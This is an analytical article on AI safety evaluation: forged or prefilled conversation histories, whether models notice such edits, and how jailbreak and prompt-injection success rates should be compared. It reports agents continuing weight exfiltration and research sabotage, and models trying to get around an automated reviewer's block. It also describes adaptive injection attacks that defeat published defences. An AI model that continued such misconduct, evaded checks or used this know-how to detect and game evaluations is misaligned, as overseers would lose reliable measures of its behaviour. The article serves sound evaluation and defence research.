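Safety evaluators also edit conversation histories, usually to put a model in a situation it would rarely reach on its own. Some models can tell that they didn't write part of the history, at least when asked. This can distort a test, because a model that treats earlier misconduct as someone else's may behave better than it would after its own misconduct.

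### Starting a model halfway through

A misalignment-continuation test checks whether an agent will carry on with a misaligned action that its conversation history shows it has already started. For example, a developer may want to know what an agent would do halfway through copying its own weights to an outside server. Waiting for the agent to start could take an enormous number of ordinary sessions, so an evaluator can instead write a transcript in which the copying has begun, present those messages as the agent's own, and see whether it continues.

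*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test built from 500 synthetic transcripts of agents stealing weights, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether they looked realistic, and the researchers' software refined them until they passed. The evaluators cut each transcript just before one of the later misaligned messages and asked the tested model for a single continuation. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged only the new reply.

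GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Models acknowledged the earlier misconduct far less often. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at 48%, and most models were below 10%. A model could avoid continuing the misconduct by returning to the user's task without mentioning what had happened.

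Robert Kirk and Alexandra Souly, who co-wrote the paper, later developed a similar test with other colleagues for *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026). Anthropic had reported a related result in its system card for Claude Opus 4, where the model generally continued an attempt to copy itself out once it believed it had started one. Anthropic suggested that the model was deferring too much to its past self, which requires that the model accepted the history as its own.

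### What Petri can edit

Petri is an open-source tool for testing models. One model, the auditor, tests another, the target, and a third scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first run on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor can write any user or system message, invent tool results, prefill the target's reply, and roll the conversation back to try another branch. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that rollback is on by default, but prefilling is now off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it.

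With these defaults, the target appears to write all of its own messages, so prefill awareness should matter much less than in a continuation test. The target may still notice an implausible tool result, which could reveal that the scenario is artificial but wouldn't show that anyone had edited its messages.

### An experiment with harmless preferences

A model that refuses to continue a harmful transcript may have recognised a forgery or may have objected to the harm. The main experiment in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* separates these explanations by using 1,527 questions to which neither answer is harmful, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. The researchers asked each question in seven wordings and kept it for a model only if that model chose the same option every time. This left between 346 and 673 questions for each of the eight models, with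 652 for Opus 4.5.

They then inserted text in one of three places:

- **The reasoning.** The model has to continue a half-finished line of thought that leans towards one option. Closed models such as Claude don't accept prefills in their hidden reasoning, so for these the researchers put the text in a visible reasoning section at the start of the reply.
- **The start of the answer.** The model has to continue an opening of about 25 words that already takes a position.
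- **An earlier turn.** The transcript contains a complete answer that the model never gave, and the user then asks for a final choice.

The first two are prefills and the third is a forged turn. In each case, the researchers measured resistance, meaning that the model's final position departed from the inserted one. They also measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, which it had to answer immediately, without reasoning. The table shows the results for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its usual preference.

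| Where the edit was | Flagged as not its own | Flagged but followed anyway | Resisted without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned a reply that it had really written. The paper combines the two kinds of error into balanced accuracy,

$$\tfrac12\big(P(\text{claims}\mid\text{own text})+P(\text{disowns}\mid\text{inserted text})\big),$$

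which is 50% for a model that guesses. If a model never disowns its own text and catches 35% of the edits, its balanced accuracy is 67.5%. The reported maximum of 68% for Opus 4.5 therefore means that it missed about two edits in three.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more, flagging 89% of the reasoning edits and 66% of the edited openings, with a false-positive rate of at most 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged anything. Each model had its own set of questions, so these comparisons are approximate.

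### Style affects detection, content affects resistance

The researchers varied who wrote the inserted text and which option it favoured. When another model rewrote a passage in its own style but kept the same argument, the odds of the passage being flagged rose almost fivefold for Opus 4.5, nearly sixfold for Sonnet 4.5 and 23-fold for Haiku 4.5, but didn't change for Gemini 3 Flash. Rewriting had almost no effect on resistance.

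By contrast, arguing against the model's preference instead of for it raised the odds of resistance much more than the odds of detection. The odds of resistance were 32 times higher for Opus 4.5 and at least 6.5 times higher for every other model. Across models and types of edit, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.08$).

Even the models that seemed unable to detect edits reacted when the style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of passages rewritten in capital letters with rows of exclamation marks, but 96% of those rewritten in cute internet baby talk. DeepSeek V3 flagged only 7.5% even of the baby-talk passages.

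A further test used 331 questions about ethics and about statements expressing, for example, a desire for more power. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the reasoning edits on these questions, compared with 49% on the harmless ones, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected explicitly, it called the question loaded or treated the earlier text as its own mistake, and almost never said that someone else had written the text. A model can therefore reject most harmful histories without recognising them as forged.

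### How much depends on being asked

The standard question understated Opus 4.5's ability to detect edits. When the model could reason before answering, it caught about 95% of the edits to its reasoning. For forged earlier turns, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to around 70% when the model could reason or when the question explained in detail how such edits work. Accuracy fell for all three kinds of edit when the question did not mention a prefill attack.

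Warning Opus 4.5 at the start of the conversation also raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But when the earlier turn was unedited, the warning made the model more likely to move away from its own previous answer, which it did 12% of the time, up from 1%.

Some experiments give the model even more help. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tells Llama 3.1 70B that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its reply, and lists signs to look for. Detection rates from such a test can show what a model can do with encouragement, but they are a poor guide to what it does in an ordinary evaluation, where nobody mentions editing.

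Models rarely comment on edits unless asked about them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* replaced one assistant message in each of 198 ordinary conversations, drawing the replacements from several sources, and asked 14 models to rate how suspicious the message was. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, while a few older GPT models did worse than chance. When asked only to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

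In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the inserted message was about an unrelated software package. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked directly, but when asked to continue the conversation, it carried on with the original subject and ignored the inserted message. A model that doesn't mention an edit may therefore still have information about it that it would reveal if asked. However, the original messages in this test came from public datasets, so the test measured whether models could spot a message that didn't fit the surrounding conversation, not whether they could recognize their own writing.

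### Altered reasoning often goes unnoticed

Experiments in 2025 suggested that models were poor at detecting changes to their reasoning. Researchers altered the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B partway through a problem, after telling the models that half of the trials would include changes. The models missed even extensive random deletions and insertions in more than half of the runs. When the researchers replaced a sentence with "I'm a pirate!", R1 reported a change 42.2% of the time and GPT-OSS only 1.4%. When they only reworded a sentence, both models identified it at about the rate expected by chance.

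These results don't necessarily conflict with the higher rates for Claude. Reasoning is often repetitive and disorganised, and most of the alterations made no difference to the final answer, so the models could ignore them. The preference experiment inserted arguments for a particular conclusion. It also tested different models, and its one DeepSeek model detected almost nothing.

The 2025 experiments also showed that an instruction can sharply raise the false-positive rate. When the researchers told R1 to answer questions incorrectly on purpose, it reported tampering in 20% of the runs they hadn't edited, up from 0.1% without that instruction. It often became confused about which wrong answer to give and attributed the confusion to editing.

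### Did Opus 4.5 really recognise 88% of the misaligned histories?

After each continuation in the misalignment test, the researchers asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not in 88% of the transcripts, far more than the 9% to 35% in the preference experiment. However, the researchers had no false-positive rate for this result. Measuring how often Opus 4.5 wrongly disowns its own messages would require transcripts in which it had really committed serious misconduct, and these are hard to obtain.

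The 88% seems to overstate how well the model recognises its own work. The researchers also created harmless versions of the same scenarios, with some transcripts from the model itself and others from different models. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 50.0%, exactly chance, when the question was similar to the one in the misalignment test, and 73.2% when the question was more detailed. If the model can't recognise its own harmless work, the misconduct itself probably prompts much of the disowning.

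The order of the questions may also have helped. The researchers asked who had written the history after Opus 4.5 had added a new reply, and a well-behaved reply would contrast sharply with the misconduct before it. In the preference experiment, Opus 4.5 cited this kind of contradiction in half of its explanations for flagging an earlier turn.

Models can also disown too much. On transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, the newer Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

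Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, provide more evidence that disowning an answer can reflect an objection to harm. They used prefills to get harmful answers from ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then asked either "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" or "Did anyone tamper with your response?"

Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, models claimed on average that they had meant 25.3% of the prefilled answers. To allow for a general tendency to accept or deny responsibility, Nguyen and colleagues calculated a recognition gap,

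$$\Delta=P(\text{claim}\mid\text{no prefill})-P(\text{claim}\mid\text{prefill}).$$

The largest gap was 74.1 percentage points, for Qwen3-14B. But when the same model was asked about tampering, the gap was zero, because it denied tampering almost every time, whether or not there had been any. Apparently it would call a harmful answer unintended but would not say that someone else had interfered.

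They also used abliteration, described earlier, to weaken the tendency to refuse in six of the models. The gap on the first question fell to within 6 points of zero in all six. Refusal probably isn't the only factor, since editing some of the smaller models in a random direction also reduced the gap. On Qwen3-14B, the random edit reduced it about as much as abliteration did.

A harmless prefill on an unrelated topic produced almost no gap on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which suggests that those models were reacting to harmful content. The two larger Gemma models had at least as large a gap with a harmless prefill as with a harmful one, so they may have been reacting to a prefill that didn't fit the request.

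### Tags that gave the edits away

Some clues that a history has been edited come from the evaluation software. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations. When Inspect saved and reloaded a conversation with GPT-5.2, it could add a hidden tag containing an encoded message identifier to the assistant's messages. The tested model received the tag, but a person checking the conversation in Inspect's transcript viewer wouldn't see it.

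Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. In the paper's comparison on chat transcripts, it attributed messages at a rate of 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On SWE-bench, the rate was 8.5 points lower with the tags, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition, that difference could easily be chance.

The quality of the work can also mislead a model about who did it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a SWE-bench transcript as their own if the agent had fixed the bug. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thinking process.

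A model's accuracy varies too much across these settings for a single figure to describe it well. With the original question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on SWE-bench and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first reduced its SWE-bench score to 52%, although reasoning had helped it greatly on the preference questions.

### Which way the error runs

Suppose a model recognises a fraction $d$ of forged histories. It continues the misconduct with probability $c_{\text{other}}$ when it recognises the forgery and $c_{\text{own}}$ when it takes the history as its own. The test measures

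$$d\,c_{\text{other}}+(1-d)\,c_{\text{own}},$$

but the developer wants to know $c_{\text{own}}$. If $d$ is 0.88, $c_{\text{other}}$ is 2% and $c_{\text{own}}$ is 30%, the test reports that the model continues 5.4% of the time. After a real misstep, it would continue more than five times as often. The test makes this model look safer than it is.

The error can also run the other way. A model that tends to follow any transcript may continue a forged crime that it would never have started. The chance that it commits the whole crime unaided is

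$$P(\text{starts})\times P(\text{continues}\mid\text{starts}).$$

If a model continues the misconduct in 40% of forged histories but would start such misconduct in only one session out of 10,000, it would start and continue in about one session out of 25,000. Treating the 40% as the model's usual rate of misconduct would make it look far worse than it is. The 40% may even be too high as an estimate of how often the model continues misconduct it started itself, since a forged history can contain a long run of misconduct that the model would have abandoned earlier.

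It is uncertain which error is larger for current models. Detection can only make a model look safer if it changes what the model does next. In the preference experiment, rewriting passages in a foreign style made Claude models much more likely to flag them but barely changed resistance, which suggests that detection has little effect on behaviour. But warning Opus 4.5 about prefills raised resistance a lot. A suspicion of editing may therefore affect behaviour mainly when something like a warning or a clumsy transcript brings it to the model's attention.

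The published measurements also cover only models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced, and newer system cards don't seem to repeat them. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a minor regression in prefill susceptibility compared with Sonnet 4.6, but this measures whether a prefill can steer the model, not whether the model notices it. The card also reports that Sonnet 5 says significantly more often than earlier models that it is being evaluated. An edited history could make a model suspect a test, but the card's figure doesn't show how often this happens.

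Outsiders can't fully repeat the preference experiment on newer Claude models, because those models reject prefills. They can still forge earlier turns, the edit that Opus 4.5 detected least often, but not the encrypted reasoning that would normally accompany those turns. A model might detect the edit because that reasoning is missing.

### Making artificial histories more reliable

Evaluators can pair each edited transcript with a matched control, an unedited transcript by the same model, then run both through the same software and ask the same question. The two should be similar in length, task and outcome, or the model may respond to those differences instead of the edit. Serious misconduct rarely has a genuine counterpart, so the closest available controls are harmless versions of the scenario and the model's own milder mistakes. Disowning 88% of forged misconduct is much weaker evidence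 that a model notices edits if it also disowns 60% of these controls than if it disowns none.

**Testers can make edits harder to detect by basing them on the model's normal answers.** Having the tested model write the inserted text isn't enough. Opus 4.5's detection rates were still 9% to 35% for passages it had written itself, under instructions to argue for a particular option. When the researchers also gave it five of its normal answers to imitate, detection fell to 6% for reasoning edits and to zero for the other two kinds. On Sonnet 4.5, detection of reasoning edits fell from 89% to 4%.

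Resistance also fell, though by less. Better imitation can therefore change a test's main result as well as hide the edit. An evaluator who has a genuine transcript with a small misstep can avoid most of this problem by rewinding to the misstep and letting the model continue from its own words.

Evaluators should check the raw requests sent to the model, since a transcript viewer may hide tags and other metadata. Tool calls should follow the format that the tested model normally uses. Removing obvious clues won't make an edited transcript indistinguishable from a real one, but it keeps evaluators from mistaking the model's reaction to a software error for self-recognition.

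**Detection and resistance should be reported separately.** A report should give the false-positive rate alongside the detection rate, say how the evaluator asked the question, and list unprompted comments on editing separately. It can also give separate continuation rates for the histories the model claimed and the ones it disowned. If a model disowns 88% of 500 transcripts, only 60 remain that it accepts as its own. If it continues none of those, the true continuation rate for similar histories could still be as high as about 5%, with 95% confidence. The 60 may also be unusually mild or well written, so this figure is only a rough guide to how the model would act after its own misstep.

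Training models to report edits more accurately is a less promising remedy. Nguyen and colleagues tried three training methods on nine models, and all three widened the recognition gap on every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. On most models, the training also made prefill attacks more successful, by as much as 28.6 percentage points on Gemma 3 27B. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking outputs with a separate safety filter instead of relying on the model's own report of whether an output was intended.

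## What does a test that assumes editing say about a deployed system?

A success rate measured with prefills may help the operator of a chat product find a weakness even if its users can't prefill anything, but it doesn't measure how often those users' attacks would succeed. How useful the rate is to the operator depends on what else the red team could do, how many attempts it had and which safeguards were running.

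### What an extra power can change

Let $R(m,a,d)$ be the share of harmful goals that attack strategy $a$ achieves against model $m$ behind defences $d$, with the same goals and scoring rule throughout. An attacker with a set of editing powers $E$ and at most $k$ attempts per goal can choose any strategy in a set $A(E,k)$. The best rate open to this attacker is

$$R^*(m,E,k,d)=\max_{a\in A(E,k)}R(m,a,d).$$

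Now suppose the attacker has a larger set of powers, $E'$, which adds prefilling. They can still do everything they could do before, because they can leave the prefill empty. So $A(E,k)$ lies inside $A(E',k)$, and the maximum over the larger set can't be smaller:

$$R^*(m,E,k,d)\le R^*(m,E',k,d).$$

An extra power therefore can't lower the best achievable rate. Neither can an extra attempt, since the attacker is free to stop early.

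The inequality holds only if the defences stay the same, and moving from a chat product to an API often changes them. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that Anthropic's safety results for Claude Opus 5 were consistently better with the Claude.ai system prompt than on the bare API. A red team that prefills a model through a bare API therefore measures the combined effect of the prefill and the missing system prompt. A provider could also monitor API customers more closely than chat users, which would lower the attack success rate on the API.

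### Why a measured rate can be too low

No red team tries every strategy, so the success rate it measures can fall far below $R^*$, though it can't exceed $R^*$ except through chance or judging errors. Suppose the best append-only attack on a model would succeed 40% of the time and the best prefill attack 90%. A red team that tries one generic prefix might measure 20%. If it then told the operator of a chat product that users who can't prefill must succeed less than 20% of the time, it would be wrong, because those users could succeed 40% of the time.

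Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that a weak search can miss attacks that usually succeed. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences were Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking untrusted text, and a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while a search that repeatedly revised its injections based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

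In both tests the attacker could only insert text into what the agent read. The results differed because of how the attacker searched for that text and how much effort went into the search. Against several defences that rely on extra training, an automated attacker trained by trial and error mostly ended up impersonating system-level instructions, much as the people who imitated role markers had done.

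Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. MELON, a defence for agents, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. Without knowledge of how MELON worked, the attacker's search beat it 76% of the time. With full knowledge, the search found injections that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

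Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for the automated search. Some of that gap may reflect the number of people trying, because only one of them had to succeed.

Developers have started to build stronger searches into their own testing. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teamer that the company trained because its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests. However, a model trained against one attacker may do well against it but badly against others.

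A measured success rate can also be too low because an artificial history makes the model more cautious than a real one would. A red team can guard against this by also running its append-only attacks and counting a goal as achieved if either kind of attack succeeds. The combined rate can't be lower than either rate alone, but it includes the attempts from both kinds of attack, so a fair comparison has to give the append-only attacker the same total number of attempts.

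### When two models swap places

Consider two invented models, each tested with the best attacks known for each setting.

| Model | Append-only attacks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 80% |
| Y | 15% | 20% |

Which model is safer depends on the deployment. X is safer in a chat product that keeps the history on its server, because only one attack in 20 succeeds against it there, but Y is much safer on a service that lets customers prefill replies.

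A company that offers both a chat product and a prefilling API has to consider where its attackers are. If a share $\lambda$ of attacks uses prefills, the overall rates are

$$X:\;0.05+0.75\lambda,\qquad Y:\;0.15+0.05\lambda.$$

They are equal when $\lambda=1/7$, so X does better when fewer than about one attack in seven uses a prefill. This calculation suits attackers who don't switch interfaces, such as people who only use the chat window. A determined attacker can open an API account, so the relevant figures for that attacker are 80% and 20%.

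Safeguards can reverse the order again. If X's host runs a filter that stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, X's prefill rate falls to 8%, below Y's 20% without a filter. A small test also makes the order less certain. If each rate came from 100 attacks, the ten-point gap between 5% and 15% would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the case for X in the chat product would be fairly weak.

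The rankings of real models change even when the attacker's editing powers stay the same. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. One attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to search for text to add to the request. Another, PRS, combines a written template with a random search for such text.

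| Model | GCG | PRS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 81% |
| Gemma 7B | 14% | 45% |

A tester who ran only GCG would have called the Llama model almost perfectly robust and preferred it to Gemma. Both models are old and small, and neither result is evidence about current products, but anyone who ranks models by a single attack risks the same mistake.

### When can two success rates be compared?

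Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates have to estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test has to measure its quantity accurately. They liken published jailbreak comparisons that use unequal numbers of tries to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

One of their experiments shows how control over the randomness of a model's output interacts with the number of attempts. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models at 49 randomness settings, sampling 49 responses to each request at each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it gave others a small chance where they had had practically none,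 and 49 attempts were often enough for one to succeed.

Controlling the randomness setting helps an attacker little with one try but a lot with many. A red team that tests each power only once may therefore wrongly conclude that some are harmless.

The second condition covers the requests and the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten political requests in another team's test set and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. They also recommend that researchers report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack. This is especially relevant to prefills, where the answer begins with the attacker's harmful text, because a judge who reads the whole answer may attribute that text to the model.

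Safeguards can make a comparison unequal even when one organisation runs every test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the safety index that the benchmarking company launched in December. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test, and gives credit for answering harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open models locally, without safety classifiers.

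The index compares some models with their surrounding defences and others without, because the company wanted to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model. That's reasonable for this purpose, though someone who downloads a model can do much more than leave out the filters. But a hospital choosing a model to run behind its own filters would want every model tested behind the same filters, or every model tested without them.

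### The strongest powers or the real ones?

Researchers disagree about which powers a test should assume an attacker has. Nasr and colleagues follow a long tradition in computer security and argue for a very strong attacker, who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. They do so because they want to find out whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence isn't secure if someone can break it in a day with a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

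The same reasoning applies to editing powers. A product's interface can change faster than the model behind it is retrained. In 2026, for example, ChatGPT restricted message editing and then restored it within months. A developer may open a new API, a partner may host the model with prefilling switched on, or someone may steal the weights. A developer who has tested only the powers users have today would not learn how the model responds to the others until after the change.

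Letting testers edit the conversation also helps them find faults that would rarely appear in ordinary conversations, as in the tests that start an agent halfway through its misconduct.

But tests that assume unrealistic powers can draw effort away from more common attacks. Suppose a company that uses model X faces 10,000 jailbreak attempts a month in its chat product and 100 through prefills. At the rates above, about 500 of the chat attacks and 80 of the prefill attacks succeed. Lowering the chat rate from 5% to 4% would prevent 100 successful attacks, more than blocking every prefill attack would. A manager who saw only the 5% and the 80% would probably fix the prefills first.

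That calculation treats every success as equally harmful, but the 100 people who bother with prefills may have worse intentions than the 10,000 who don't. The numbers can also change quickly once someone publishes an attack that works 80% of the time.

Boreiko and colleagues offered an early version of the realistic approach. Their attacker sends one message to a chat model and can't prefill the reply, drop the system prompt or change the chat template. The message also has to pass a filter that measures how unusual its pairs of neighbouring tokens are. They set the filter to let through 99.9% of ordinary text, assuming that a real provider could feasibly block gibberish.

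The filter stopped nearly all the original GCG and PRS attacks. But when Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS to produce more ordinary text, it succeeded 82% of the time on average across the ten models, compared with 89% for the original version without the filter. A stricter filter, set to let through 95% of ordinary text, held PRS to a success rate of about 25% on Llama 2 7B in a smaller test. Realistic limits on the attacker didn't make most of these models safe, and the stricter filter would have blocked more legitimate users. Even the lenient filter rejected 69% of requests translated into Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English, so how realistic it is depends on which languages a product's users write in.

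The study by Boreiko and colleagues also shows that the two approaches overlap. It restricts what the attacker can edit, but gives them full access to the model's internals to get a cautious estimate of safety. A tester can assume an attacker has unlimited knowledge and patience but can make only the edits that a product permits. For most decisions about a particular product, this seems the better default. Attackers can learn how a product works and keep trying, but they can't enter a prefill through a text box.

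The choice then depends on the decision.

| Decision | Attack to test |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a model's weights | Every edit, including changes to the weights, with no outside safeguards |
| Whether to launch a chat product with server-held history | New messages, resets and any editing the interface allows, with the product's safeguards on |
| Whether to add prefilling or branching | The same attacker with and without the new power |
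| Whether a defence works | The strongest adaptive attack within the powers that the defence is supposed to withstand |
| Where to spend a security budget | The powers of known attackers, weighted by how often they try and how much harm a success does |

Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether training models against prefills also makes them better at resisting ordinary attacks. If it did, the training would be useful even where nobody can prefill. The evidence so far is discouraging, since training a model against one kind of forgery has often failed to protect it from another.

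### What two developers disclose

Developers publish such results mainly in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September. Anthropic published its cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 in June and July. The table compares what these cards disclose about robustness.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | No mention of prefills or edited histories in the robustness section | Sonnet 5 slightly more susceptible to prefills and to harmful system prompts than Sonnet 4.6 |
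| Attempts | Multi-turn jailbreaks by number of attempts; injection within 1, 10 and 15 | Injection within 1 and 15 |
| Safeguards | Off for jailbreak tests, on for an outside injection test | Results with the Claude.ai system prompt and on the bare API, according to NeuralTrust |

Anthropic reports two regressions in Sonnet 5 together, one involving prefills and the other harmful system prompts. Any API customer can write a harmful system prompt, so that regression affects the model as sold. Newer Claude models reject prefills from outside callers, so the prefill regression matters mainly if Anthropic restores the feature or loses control of the weights. A reader who didn't know about this restriction would probably worry more about the prefill regression than the system prompt one.

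For Astra, OpenAI tested jailbreaks on the model alone, without the classifiers that run in production. The results are more useful for judging what would happen if the other layers failed, and shouldn't be read as ChatGPT's failure rate. OpenAI describes its layers of defence as the model's own refusals, automated classifiers, and later detection and disruption of threats. It also makes Astra more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk, so two customers can face different defences while using the same model.

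Astra succeeds on the multi-turn jailbreak test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attacks, which is demanding when $n is large. The attackers adapt to Astra's answers, but OpenAI doesn't state whether they can delete a refusal and try again from the same point. The test is much like Crescendo if they can, and much like an append-only chat if they can't.

Scores on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts call for more caution, because attacker models wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those models' low scores are therefore expected. Suppose two models each fail 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, that model will fail all of them and the second will fail 10%. The second will look ten times as safe, even though the two are equally robust.

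This may affect one of OpenAI's headline comparisons, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI built that set in the same way, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI had an attacker not used in training write half of the fixed prompts, to check that Astra's gains weren't limited to familiar attackers. It also used unfamiliar attackers in the multi-turn test, where Astra again did better than earlier models.

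Within a single card, the measured improvement in injection resistance depends heavily on the test. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections, up from 96.23%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold improvement. At Astra's failure rate on the internal test, 15 independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of at least one success, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder as well as more numerous.

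Comparing the two companies' figures is harder still. On Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 27.0%, while Schneier on Security gives Anthropic's figure as 20.0% within 15 attempts. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different safeguards, and OpenAI notes that its comparison values for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. The seven-point difference for one model is larger than many of the differences between models.

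Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% therefore doesn't show that Astra is about four times as vulnerable. If the attacks in OpenAI's test were harder for Astra by the same ratio as for Sol, Astra would have scored about 6.3% in Anthropic's test. Opus 5 would still have done better, but nobody knows whether that ratio holds for models other than Sol.

Testing many models in one place avoids some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Within 15 injections, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter argues that a company hosting an open model needs to know how well it behaves by default. That is a good reason to test the model without extra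 safeguards, but a company that adds its own filters still has to test the model with those filters in place.

Even an accurate estimate of a filter's benefit in one product may not apply to another. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Safeguards reduced the success rate by about 70% there, but by more than 98% in the browser.

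Edited histories may also appear in parts of a card that aren't about attackers. In one of its alignment tests, OpenAI starts each run just after an automated reviewer has blocked a command, then checks whether the model tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI doesn't state who wrote the steps before the block. If Astra didn't write them, its better score could partly reflect how it treats a history that isn't its own.

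These results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A robustness figure from September therefore may not hold for the version customers use by the end of the year.

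### A short reporting form

A testing tool's settings can determine most of these conditions without anyone mentioning them. Promptfoo's *Custom Strategy*, a guide to writing automated multi-turn attacks, describes the same stateful setting that stops Hydra from rewinding. A separate option hides the target's answers from the attacking model, leaving that model much less able to adapt.

Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-Turn Conversations* describes a commercial red-teaming product that has multi-turn attacks turned off by default. The tester can connect it to targets that store the conversation history on either the server or the client. Two companies could therefore run the same tool on the same model but test it against quite different attackers.

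The form below could accompany any published success rate. The last column gives example entries for the prefill test of the invented model X.

| Field | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the history | Client or server, and whether the tester used the product or the API | Client, through the API |
| Permitted edits | Every reset, rewind, forged turn, prefill or injection the attacker could use | Prefills only |
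| Attempts | Number per goal, what carries over between them, and whether the attacker adapts | One per goal, using the strongest prefix from earlier tests |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, who judges it, how often the judge is wrong, and how repeated attempts are combined | Specific harmful help; two people judge each answer without seeing the prefix |
| Safeguards present | System prompt, filters, monitoring and account checks | None |
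| Deployment claimed | The product, model version and date the result applies to | Model X, current version, on hosts that allow prefilling and add no filters |
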